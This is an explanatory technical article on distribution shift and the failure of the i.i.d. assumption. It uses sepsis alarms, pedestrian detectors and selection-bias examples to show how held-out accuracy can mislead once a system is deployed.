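# Why the i.i.d. assumption fails in deployed medical, military and driving systems

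## What the i.i.d. assumption says and what it makes possible

In statistics and machine learning, the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption is that all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. Developers of medical, driving and military systems measure accuracy on cases they already have, but the people who will use a system care about its accuracy on future cases. The i.i.d. assumption is the usual justification for using measured accuracy to estimate future accuracy.

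The i.i.d. assumption often fails in practice. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the cases a system handles in use. Older work calls this "dataset shift", after the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The book gives the example of a spam filter that takes years to build and then receives new kinds of spam.

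A sepsis alarm, for example, predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its input X is what the hospital has on record about the patient at a given hour, such as age, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results. The outcome Y is whether the patient becomes septic in the next twelve hours. The distribution P(X,Y) gives a probability to every combination of X and Y. It determines how often a 70-year-old with a fever and low blood pressure turns up on the ward, and how often such a patient becomes septic. Nobody knows this distribution, and the hospital has only a sample from it.

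"Identically distributed" means that every patient, whether in the training data or admitted next winter, comes from the same P(X,Y). "Independent" means that one patient's record and outcome carry no further information about another's. Textbooks sometimes confuse the two. Scardapane (2024), in *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland*, explains independence as a lack of bias in collection and illustrates bias with car photographs taken near a Tesla dealership. Those photographs could be independent of one another, but they come from a distribution with too many Teslas, which violates the assumption that the data are identically distributed.

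### Risk and the measures of performance

A loss function puts a number on each mistake. The simplest, the zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk, or expected loss, of a prediction rule h is its average loss over the whole distribution:

L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

The empirical risk is the average over the n cases at hand:

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

With the zero-one loss, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. When some errors are worse than others, a different loss is needed. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) describes a fire alarm for which a missed fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner, the value of the house, and a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000, so one miss counts as much as 1,500 false alarms. Missing a case of sepsis is likewise far worse than sending a nurse to the bedside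 unnecessarily, though nobody can state the ratio so exactly.

Accuracy also misleads when the outcome is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients become septic, and the alarm fires for 400 of them and for 950 of the other 9,500. Its accuracy is 89.5%. An alarm that never fires would reach 95%. Clinicians therefore use more specific measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of septic patients for whom the alarm fires, here 400 of 500, or 80%.
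- Specificity is the share of non-septic patients for whom it stays silent, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct, here 400 of 1,350, or about 30%.

All of these depend on a threshold, since the alarm fires when the model's score is high enough. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not use a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random septic patient above a random non-septic one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so halving every score would not change it.

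Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which the AUROC does not measure. If a sepsis alarm is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk become septic. Statisticians check calibration by fitting a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted risks. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 are ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. An intercept above 0, with the slope held at 1, means the predicted risks are too low on average.

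### What a held-out test can establish

Developers train a model by searching for a rule with low empirical risk, in the hope that its risk is low too. The risk can still be high even when the i.i.d. assumption holds. Scardapane gives the example of a lookup table that stores every training case with its outcome and returns a default answer for everything else. The table has zero empirical risk but is useless for new cases. Developers therefore run a held-out test, which measures how well the rule performs on cases set aside from the same collection as the training data.

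If those cases played no part in choosing h, then under the i.i.d. assumption each of them works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability L(h). The question becomes how many tosses it takes to learn the bias of a coin. Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. For n independent quantities between 0 and 1, the probability that their average lies ε or more from its expected value is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

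ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With 10,000 test cases, the margin is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.0136. So a held-out test on 10,000 independent cases estimates true accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points in at least 95% of repetitions. The margin does not depend on the size of the population, the complexity of the model or the shape of P(X,Y).

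Halving the margin takes four times as many test cases, and 1,000 cases give a margin of 4.3 points. Measures that use only part of the test set are less certain than accuracy. In the example above, sensitivity is calculated from only the 500 septic patients, so its margin is about 6 points.

Calling data a "test set" does not by itself provide these guarantees, as Seldin stresses. A team that tries several models on the same test cases and keeps the best has used those cases for selection, so the winner's score tends to overstate its performance. The effect is modest if the team keeps count of the models it tries. For the best of 100 models fixed in advance, the margin must hold for all 100 at once, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(200/δ) and widens the margin from 1.4 to 2.0 points.

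This argument uses the two halves of the i.i.d. assumption at different points. The proof needs independence to replace the expectation of a product with the product of the expectations. Identical distribution matters later, when someone uses the result as a forecast. Hoeffding's inequality concerns the mean of whatever distribution the test cases came from. Applying it to next winter's patients requires the separate assumption that they come from the same distribution, which no number of test cases can support.

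### When cases are not independent

Seldin distinguishes two ways the assumption can fail. If the data are dependent, the measured error may approach the true error more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or never reach it. If new cases come from another distribution, the measured error estimates the error on the original distribution rather than on the new cases.

Frames of video from the same drive are not independent. Suppose a developer tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 frames, 200 from each of 50 drives. Frames from one drive share the street, the weather, the light and the camera, so if the detector fails on one frame, it will probably fail on its neighbours. Let ρ be the correlation between the losses on two frames of the same drive, σ² the variance of a single loss and m the number of frames per drive. The variance of the total loss over a drive is the sum of m variances of σ²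 each and m(m−1) covariances of ρσ² each, which equals mσ²[1+(m−1)ρ]. If the frames were independent, it would be mσ². Survey statisticians call the ratio of the two, 1+(m−1)ρ, the design effect. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With m = 200 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 100.5, so the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 100 independent cases. The margin grows from 1.4 points to nearly 14.

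| Correlation within a drive | Effective number of cases | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.4 points |
| 0.05 | 913 | 4.5 points |
| 0.2 | 245 | 8.7 points |
| 0.5 | 100 | 13.6 points |
| 1 | 50 | 19.2 points |

The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the same formula for students in seminar groups and puts most correlations found in practice between 0 and 0.20. Frames a fraction of a second apart are presumably more alike than students in a seminar, but even a correlation of 0.05 triples the margin.

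Using an effective number of cases in Hoeffding's formula is only a rule of thumb, because the proof requires independent cases. Treating each drive's error rate as a single observation gives a strict bound. If the drives are independent, so are the 50 rates, and each lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is 19 points however strongly the frames within a drive are correlated. Adding frames from the same drives hardly helps. At ρ = 0.5, ten times as many frames would still amount to about 100 cases, while spreading the original 10,000 frames over 500 drives would raise the effective number to about 950.

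Dependence between the training data and the test data causes a different kind of harm. Alafate, Freund and colleagues (2020) report an example in *Experimental design for bathymetry editing*. Ships map the sea floor with echo sounders, and human editors mark each depth measurement as good or bad. The team trained a classifier to help with the marking, using a collection of more than 400 million measurements that they at first split at random into a training set and a test set. The test AUROC was 0.9975, but accuracy fell significantly on cruises with no measurements in the training set.

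The reason was that bad measurements come in long stretches, so the random split put almost every test measurement between training measurements with the same label. The classifier could do well by using latitude, longitude or time of day to learn where the bad stretches began and ended, while ignoring the features that make a measurement bad. The test result was therefore biased upward, and a larger random split would have narrowed its margin of error without removing the bias.

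Alafate and colleagues then assigned whole cruises, or segments of 100,000 measurements, to either the training set or the test set. The AUROC dropped considerably, and the lower figure better predicted future performance. A hospital runs into the same problem if it splits hourly records at random, because Tuesday's record of a patient can end up in the training set and Wednesday's in the test set. Splitting by patient avoids this. For data with a time order, Seldin suggests training on the earlier cases and testing on the later ones, which also gives some idea of how much the world changes in between.

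### When the distribution is not the same

Splitting the data by patient or by cruise roughly restores independence, but it doesn't help if future cases come from a different distribution. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a rule chosen for low empirical risk may fail severely in that case. They add that progress requires assumptions about the kind of shift, since no model can handle a distribution that bears no resemblance to its training data.

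The standard way to sort shifts starts from the fact that a joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the factorization P(X)P(Y|X), P(X) is the mix of patients and P(Y|X) is the risk of sepsis for a patient with given readings. In P(Y)P(X|Y), P(Y) is how common sepsis is and P(X|Y) is the distribution of readings among septic and non-septic patients. Each form of shift changes one factor in a factorization and leaves the other unchanged.

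In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a hospital opens a geriatric ward and its average patient becomes much older, but a patient with given readings has the same risk as before. Similarly, a pedestrian detector trained on daytime video is then used at night, or an army trains a vehicle classifier on desert images and uses it in a forest.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how often each outcome occurs while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, an outbreak can double the share of patients with pneumonia without changing how pneumonia looks on an X-ray. New cycle lanes can increase cyclists from 1% to 10% of a city's road users. When war breaks out, hostile aircraft can become a much larger share of radar contacts while the echoes of both hostile and civilian aircraft stay the same.

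In concept shift, the relation P(Y|X) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. When a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, a chart that used to count as negative may count as positive. When a state bans right turns on red, a car turning right at a red light must wait even if the junction is empty. When an enemy starts moving ammunition in civilian trucks, an image of such a truck no longer reliably indicates a civilian.

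The literature uses these terms less consistently than the definitions above suggest. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found one published definition of covariate shift in which P(Y|X) changes, although the term usually means that P(Y|X) stays fixed. They also hold that covariate shift occurs only where X causes Y, as when a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift only where Y causes X, as when a disease produces symptoms. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) drops this causal requirement and treats the factorization of P(X, Y) that matches each kind of shift as merely convenient. This looser reading seems better for a sepsis alarm, because its inputs include both causes of sepsis, such as age, and effects of it, such as fever.

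Label shift normally changes P(Y|X) as well. If sepsis becomes more common and septic patients look the same, then by Bayes' rule a given set of readings indicates sepsis with a higher probability than before. By convention, this is still called label shift because P(X|Y) has stayed the same. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) points out that estimates that assume covariate shift tend to differ conspicuously from those that assume label shift.

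Time, place and selection are causes of shift, and each can produce any of its forms, which are covariate, label and concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues insist on separating causes from forms because people so often use the name of a cause as if it described what had changed. Over ten years at one hospital, the patient population may grow older (covariate shift), an epidemic may come (label shift) and the definition of sepsis may change (concept shift). Moving the system to another hospital can bring all three forms in a day. The form that selection produces depends on whether the inputs, the outcome or both affect the chance of entering the data. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) adds that an adversary trying to get past a classifier can introduce any shift and keep changing it. A system's own decisions can also change the data it later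 receives.

The forms of shift can also occur together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which both factors change, partly because they thought it was rarer and partly because they thought it was impossible to solve. The seafloor data suggest that it is not so rare. The measurements came from 17 organisations working largely in different regions, and the share of bad measurements ranged from under 0.01% to 13.12%, so P(Y) differed. Some organisations had less attentive editors, so the same measurement could get a different label, which is a difference in P(Y|X). When Alafate and colleagues tested models from one region on data from another, the AUROC was 0.5 or lower for some pairs. Label shift alone cannot cause this, because the AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed within each class, which label shift does not change. In all nine regions for which they list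 the comparison, a model trained on that region alone also beat a model trained on all the data, by between 0.73% and 6.94% in AUROC, so adding data did not solve the problem.

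## How much error a shift can cause

Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 95% of clear-weather images and 60% of snowy ones. If 2% of the test images show snow, its measured accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60%, or 94.3%. In a city where half the images show snow, its accuracy is 77.5%. Neither the detector nor P(Y|X) has changed, so this is a covariate shift.

When a share s of the images contain snow, accuracy is 0.95 − 0.35s, so it falls by 3.5 points for every ten-point rise in that share. The developer could have roughly predicted this drop by reporting accuracy separately for images with and without snow. A test set of 10,000 images with 2% snow contains only 200 snowy ones, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 9.6 points, against 1.4 for the whole set.

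Looking at the worst case is one way to avoid guessing the future mix. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, judges a model by its risk in the worst environment where it might be used. For this detector, the worst environment is permanent snow, where its accuracy is 60%. He concedes that a single hard environment can then dominate the comparison. Two detectors that do equally badly in snow would tie, even if one were much better in clear weather.

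### Importance weights

If the future mix is known, the old test data can be enough to predict the new accuracy. Let r(x) be the average loss of a model h on cases with input x. Under covariate shift r(x) is the same in training and in use, so only the probabilities of the inputs differ. Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) turns the risk in use into an average over the training distribution:

L_use(h) = Σ p_use(x) r(x) = Σ p_train(x) · [p_use(x)/p_train(x)] · r(x) = E_train[w(X) ℓ(h(X), Y)]

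The ratio w(x) = p_use(x)/p_train(x) is the importance weight. A snowy image gets a weight of 0.50/0.02 = 25 and a clear one 0.50/0.98 = 0.51. Of the 10,000 test images, the detector is right on 120 snowy and 9,310 clear ones, whose weights add up to 3,000 + 4,750 = 7,750. Dividing by the total weight of all the test images, 10,000, gives 77.5%, the accuracy in the snowy city.

The weights also show when a shift does harm. They average 1 over the training distribution, so the change in risk is a covariance:

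L_use(h) − L_train(h) = E[wℓ] − E[w]E[ℓ] = Cov(w, ℓ)

Risk rises if the model tends to be wrong on the cases that become more common, and falls if it tends to be right on them. The change in risk is the covariance of the weights and the loss, so it cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, which are 3.43 and 0.232 here. A shift with weights this uneven could therefore add as much as 79.5 points to the detector's original error of 5.7%, but that would require the newly common images to be exactly the ones the detector gets wrong. The move to half snow adds 16.8 points.

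Uneven weights also make the estimate less certain, because half of the total weight now rests on 200 images. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 10,000²/127,551, or about 784. Hoeffding's inequality has a version for quantities with different ranges. If one takes the number of snowy images as given, it yields the usual margin with 784 in place of 10,000, which is 4.9 points. For a city with half snow, the result depends on the test set as follows:

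| Snow among 10,000 test images | Weight of a snowy image | Effective sample size | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 5 | 3,600 | 2.3 points |
| 2% | 25 | 784 | 4.9 points |
| 0.1% | 500 | 40 | 21.5 points |
| 0% | undefined | none | none |

In the last row p_train(x) is zero for snowy images, so the derivation divides by zero. Weighting can't help because there are no snowy training images to weight. The clear images represent only half of the future cases, so the accuracy in use could be anything from 47.5% (always wrong in snow) to 97.5% (always right in snow). Importance weighting therefore works only if every input that occurs in use can also occur in training and, as the derivation assumed, P(Y|X) is unchanged.

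### When the outcome becomes rarer

A similar calculation works for label shift, using the rates of outcomes instead of weather. Suppose a sepsis alarm has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, and 10% of a hospital's patients become septic. Among 10,000 patients, it fires for 600 of the 1,000 septic ones and 900 of the other 9,000, so its PPV, the share of alarms that are correct, is 600/1,500, or 40%. At a hospital where 2% become septic, the same alarm fires for 120 of 200 septic patients and 980 of the other 9,800, and its PPV falls to 120/1,100, or about 11%.

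Accuracy, however, rises from 87.0% to 89.4%, because the alarm is better at recognising healthy patients than sick ones and there are now more healthy patients. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not change. A team that watched only these measures would not notice that the alarm had lost most of its value to the nurses.

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same result faster. An alarm multiplies the odds of sepsis by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), which is 0.60/0.10 = 6. Odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 6 to 49, a probability of 11%.

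The shift also makes predicted risks too high. If they were well calibrated at the first hospital, each patient's correct odds at the second are (2/98)/(10/90), or 0.18, times the predicted odds. This changes every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so the calibration slope stays at 1 while the intercept falls to about −1.7. These results assume that septic patients look the same at both hospitals. If the second hospital saw milder cases, sensitivity would probably fall too.

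### A bound for shifts in general

The calculations so far need one factor of the distribution to stay fixed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound on the error in use that does not. They consider a classifier h from some class H, for instance all linear classifiers. With S for the training ("source") distribution and T for the distribution in use ("target"), the bound is:

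ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the error on the training distribution, which a held-out test estimates.

The middle term, ½ d(S, T), measures how much the inputs differ. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on inputs from S and how often they disagree on inputs from T. More familiar measures of divergence compare the probabilities of every possible set of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues avoid them because nobody can estimate them accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because they include differences that don't affect the mistakes a classifier in H can make.

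The last term, λ, is the combined error ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*) of the classifier h\* in H that minimizes this sum. If no classifier in H does well on both distributions, λ is large.

The proof takes three steps. When h is wrong about a case from T, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement on T. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on S by at most ½ d(S, T). On S, h and h\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

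For the snow example, the bound is correct but very loose, so it is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a forecast. The detector's error at 2% snow is 5.7%. Suppose H contains two models that agree on every clear image and disagree on every snowy one, so the divergence term is 50% − 2% = 48%. Suppose also that the best single model is right on 96% of clear images and 90% of snowy ones. Its error is then 4.1% at 2% snow and 7% at 50% snow, and λ, the sum of the two, is about 11%. Adding the three terms gives a bound of about 65% for the snowy city, where the detector's actual error is 22.5%.

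A developer can estimate the divergence without any labels from the place of use. The method is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from inputs in use. If it does no better than guessing, the estimated divergence is zero, and if it separates them perfectly, the estimate takes its maximum value of 2. The price is a further sampling term in the bound:

4√( (2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and D is the VC dimension, which measures the complexity of the class H. Linear classifiers with nine features have a VC dimension of 10. At 95% confidence, the term for these classifiers is 0.57 with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 0.07 with a million. So the guarantee requires a lot of data even for a simple model.

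Nobody can estimate λ from unlabelled data alone, because it includes an error on outcomes at the place of use. Suppose a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis that reverses the correct answer for 20% of charts, while its patients stay the same. The divergence is zero, but an alarm that was wrong on 5% of charts under the old definition is wrong on between 15% and 25% under the new one. λ is at least 20%, because any classifier is wrong on each reversed chart under one definition or the other. The new definition doesn't change the charts themselves, so somebody has to check outcomes at the hospital to notice the shift.

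Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling rules to differ little between domains in practice, and were most interested in the case where λ is small. The evidence on tabular data (below) goes against that expectation.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for assumptions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner that has labelled training cases but only unlabelled cases from the place of use. They examine three assumptions that might help it: the inputs have similar distributions in training and in use, some classifier in the learner's class does well in both, and P(Y|X) is the same in both. If either of the first two assumptions fails, the remaining two do not guarantee success, whichever algorithm the learner uses.

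An unchanged P(Y|X) is a weak assumption because it only means that each input has the same answer everywhere. A developer can be sure that this holds for snowy images and still have no snowy images to learn from. The theorems also show that some pairs of tasks look identical in the data available to the learner, yet importance weighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

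Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But most of these cases can be unlabelled ones from the place of use, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

A popular approach tries to avoid the divergence term by learning features whose distribution is the same in both places. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a simple counterexample in which a model has such features and a low error on the training distribution but still fails in use. Label shift alone creates the difficulty. If 10% of patients become septic at one hospital and 2% at another, a feature that identifies sepsis well must have different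 distributions at the two. Arjovsky makes this point about photographs of cows and camels. When the share of cows changes, forcing the feature distributions to match discards information about which animal is in the picture.

Assuming only that the shift is small also does little to help. Suppose "small" means that the ratio of the two densities, the same ratio used in the importance weights, stays close to 1 on average. Arjovsky restates a result by Hu and colleagues that under this assumption, with a classification loss, the model with the lowest training risk also has the lowest worst-case risk. Ordinary training is then already the best choice. To do better, a developer needs to know something about the direction of the shift as well as its size.

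### Which form of shift does the damage

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied shifts in tabular data, such as census and traffic records. They used their testbed, WhyShift, to test models trained in one state, city or year on data from another. To divide a loss of accuracy between causes, they used the method of *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares the two populations on inputs that occur in both. Any difference in loss on these shared inputs comes from a change in P(Y|X), or concept shift. The rest comes from differences in the mix of inputs. In the snow example, the method would attribute all 16.8 lost points to the mix.

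They found 169 pairs of places or times with a drop of more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop. (Their introduction puts the share of pairs with mainly concept shift at 80%, which is still a large majority.) The eight examples they plot range widely:

| Task and move | Drop in accuracy | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.191 |
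| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 points | 65% | 0.501 |
| Change of residence, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.379 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.749 |
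| Income, younger to older people (artificial) | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.841 |

R² measures how well a straight line predicts a model's accuracy in the new setting from its accuracy in the old one.

These results may not apply widely, because the 169 pairs come from a handful of datasets, none of them clinical. In older benchmarks that compare demographic groups, Liu and colleagues found that a model for the largest group performed almost as well on the smallest group as the best possible model for that group. They expect concept shift to be less common in vision and language, where people label the input from its content, so it usually contains most of what determines the label. For example, snow is visible in a detector's camera image, but a table of patient data may leave out smoking, diet or income.

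They attribute the concept shift mainly to missing variables, and one of their experiments supports this. When they added a census variable for English proficiency to the income model, the drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent change in P(Y|X) had therefore come from omitting that variable.

This means that the form of a shift depends partly on what the developer records. Let U be a variable missing from the data, such as frailty. Then:

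P(Y|X) = Σ P(U|X) P(Y|X,U)

Suppose that among patients with a given set of readings, 30% of the frail ones and 10% of the others become septic. If half of these patients at one hospital are frail, their average risk is 20%. At another hospital, where 90% are frail, patients with the same readings have an average risk of 28%. The disease behaves the same way at both hospitals, so this would be covariate shift if frailty were on the chart, but because frailty is not recorded, it is concept shift.

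*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) examines shifts in a hidden variable that affects both the inputs X and the outcome Y. Such a shift can change P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all at once, in which case neither the covariate-shift assumption nor the label-shift assumption holds. In one of the paper's simulations, Y rises with X in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data shows it falling, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed to be robust to shift behaved much like the plain regression. Giving the model summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and spread, restored the correct direction, because these statistics carry some information about the hidden variable.

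### Whether a better test score helps

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that the image model with the best held-out score often remains the best after a shift, even if its accuracy falls. Across many models, accuracy on familiar data correlated strongly with accuracy on shifted data for variants of two standard image collections, for satellite images and for wildlife photographs. The pattern held across architectures, training-set sizes and training times. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions and, more worryingly for medicine, for a collection of tissue slides.

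A correlation like this helps in choosing between models but does not ensure that the chosen one is good enough. In the artificial shift from younger to older people, R² was 0.841, but the drop was still 11.2 points. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates how well a model performs in the new setting from how often pairs of models agree with each other, which requires no labels from that setting. But a change in the correct answers does not affect this agreement, so the method would not warn the hospital with the new sepsis definition.

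Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, with 200 configurations each, on tabular data and found the correlation much less dependable. In the table above, R² is highest in the two cases where a change in the mix of inputs caused most of the performance loss, and lower in all six where concept shift did. Within those six, a larger share of concept shift does not consistently mean a lower R². The taxi data have the largest share and the highest R², while the accident data have the smallest share and almost no correlation. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) is more optimistic that better accuracy on familiar data will bring gains under shift. The two studies use different tasks, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of tasks matters a lot.

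The correlation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy after a shift can even turn negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to cause this. Roughly, a model has to use irrelevant features to fit wrong labels, which has little effect on accuracy until those features shift.

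An example of Arjovsky's shows how this reversal can happen even without noisy labels. Let X₁ be a cause of the outcome and X₂ an effect of it, with

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = βY + noise

where X₁ and each noise term have a variance of 1, and β depends on the place. With β = 10 in training, the best linear model relies almost entirely on X₂ and has a mean squared error of 0.01. A model that uses only X₁ has an error of 1, a hundred times worse. If β is −200 in use, the error of the first model is about 865, while that of the second is still 1. A held-out test would have picked the wrong model by a wide margin.

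Variables that are not causes can still be worth keeping. Reddy and colleagues cite a study by Nastl and Hardt of 16 tabular datasets, in which models with all available variables did better than models restricted to causal ones, on both familiar and shifted data. This is compatible with Arjovsky's example if real shifts are usually milder than a jump from 10 to −200, since the model with both variables still does better there as long as β in use stays between about 3 and 17. However, Cai and Ye, in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, presented in 2025, report that deep-learning models that excel on i.i.d. tables often deteriorate as the data change over time. They trace part of the problem to how developers split data for training and validation.

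## Sample selection bias: data that were never a fair sample

Sample selection bias is distribution shift that arises during data collection, because some cases were more likely than others to enter the data. It can occur even if nothing changes over time and the system is never moved to a new site. A hospital's sepsis records, for example, cover only people who reached the hospital and had their blood results recorded.

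Let S be 1 for a case that enters the data and 0 for one that does not. Developers train on P(X,Y|S=1), but in use the system handles cases from P(X,Y). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(X,Y|S=1) = P(X,Y) · P(S=1|X,Y) / P(S=1)

If patients of some kind are half as likely as the average patient to enter the data, their share of the data is half what it should be. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguishes four cases by what the probability of selection depends on:

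| Selection depends on | Resulting shift | What a correction requires |
|---|---|---|
| Neither X nor Y | None | Nothing |
| X only | Covariate shift | Inputs from the whole population, without outcomes |
| Y only | Label shift | How common each outcome is in the population |
| Both X and Y | Any form | Outside knowledge of how selection works |

### Selection on the inputs

Suppose a hospital measures lactate, a sign of poor blood flow, in most patients over 60 and in few younger ones, and a developer keeps only the patients with a measurement. If nothing but age affects who gets measured, the 70-year-olds in the data are as sick as other 70-year-olds, so P(Y|X,S=1) = P(Y|X). The importance weight of the previous section becomes

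w(x) = P(S=1) / P(S=1|x)

A developer can estimate P(S=1|x) by training a classifier to tell selected cases from unselected ones, which requires the inputs of both. Zadrozny tested the weights on charity donation records, keeping 30% of low-income donors and 90% of high-income donors. The average donation in the full data was 15.62. Over 1,000 repetitions, the unweighted average of the selected donations was consistently too high, while the weighted average centred on 15.62 and varied slightly more.

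Some learning methods hardly need the correction. A logistic regression estimates P(Y|X) directly, so with enough data it reaches the same result from a biased sample, provided that every input has some chance of selection. The model must also be able to fit the true relationship, because a straight line fitted to a curve follows it best where the data are densest. In an experiment on census data, Zadrozny made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. As the training set grew, the harm to logistic regression shrank, but a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the inputs as independent of one another once the outcome is known, got worse.

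A test result, however, averages over all inputs, so selection affects it whatever the learning method. Zadrozny therefore considers correcting for selection more important in testing than in training.

All this requires X to include everything that affects selection. To predict the side effects of a treatment, a developer should include whatever doctors considered when deciding whom to treat, even if it has no influence on side effects. This is often impossible. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a method that needs full observation of only some of the variables behind selection, such as income and education, plus summary statistics for the other candidate variables. The method gives an upper bound on the size of the bias.

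### Selection on the outcome

Researchers often select on the outcome deliberately. If sepsis is rare, a team may keep every septic patient's record and only one in ten of the others. *How to be fair?* (2024) shows what this does to predictions. When selection depends only on the outcome and on which group a person belongs to, it multiplies the odds of the outcome for everyone in the group by

δ = P(S=1|Y=1) / P(S=1|Y=0)

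Here there is one group and δ is 10. A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which become 10 to 19 in the data, so a model trained on them predicts a risk of 34%. Dividing the predicted odds by 10 corrects this.

The team can do so because it chose δ, but someone who receives only the finished dataset cannot calculate δ. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) recounts a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, under standard assumptions, P(Y|X) can be recovered from selected data alone only if selection is independent of Y given X. Someone who also knows the frequency of sepsis in the population can calculate δ by dividing the odds of sepsis in the data by the odds in the population.

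An unusual frequency of disease does not prove that selection depended on the outcome. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out that selection on the inputs also changes the frequency of outcomes. A sample with too many old people will contain too many cases of sepsis, but its P(Y|X) is still right, and dividing the odds by a correction factor would make it wrong.

### Selection on both

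When selection depends on both the inputs and the outcome, the data can show a relation that does not exist. Suppose 20% of people carry a genetic marker that has nothing to do with a disease, which 10% of people have. Doctors test 90% of those who have the marker, the disease or both, because carriers are on a screening list and the disease causes symptoms. They test 10% of everyone else. For 10,000 people, the numbers are:

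| Group | People | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and disease | 200 | 180 |
| Marker only | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| Disease only | 800 | 720 |
| Neither | 7,200 | 720 |

Among tested people, 180 of the 1,800 carriers (10%) have the disease, compared with 720 of the 1,440 non-carriers (50%). A model trained on these people learns to treat the marker as protective. It would be perfectly calibrated on a held-out set of other tested people. Applied to all 10,000 people, it would predict 4,200 cases, when only 1,000 people have the disease.

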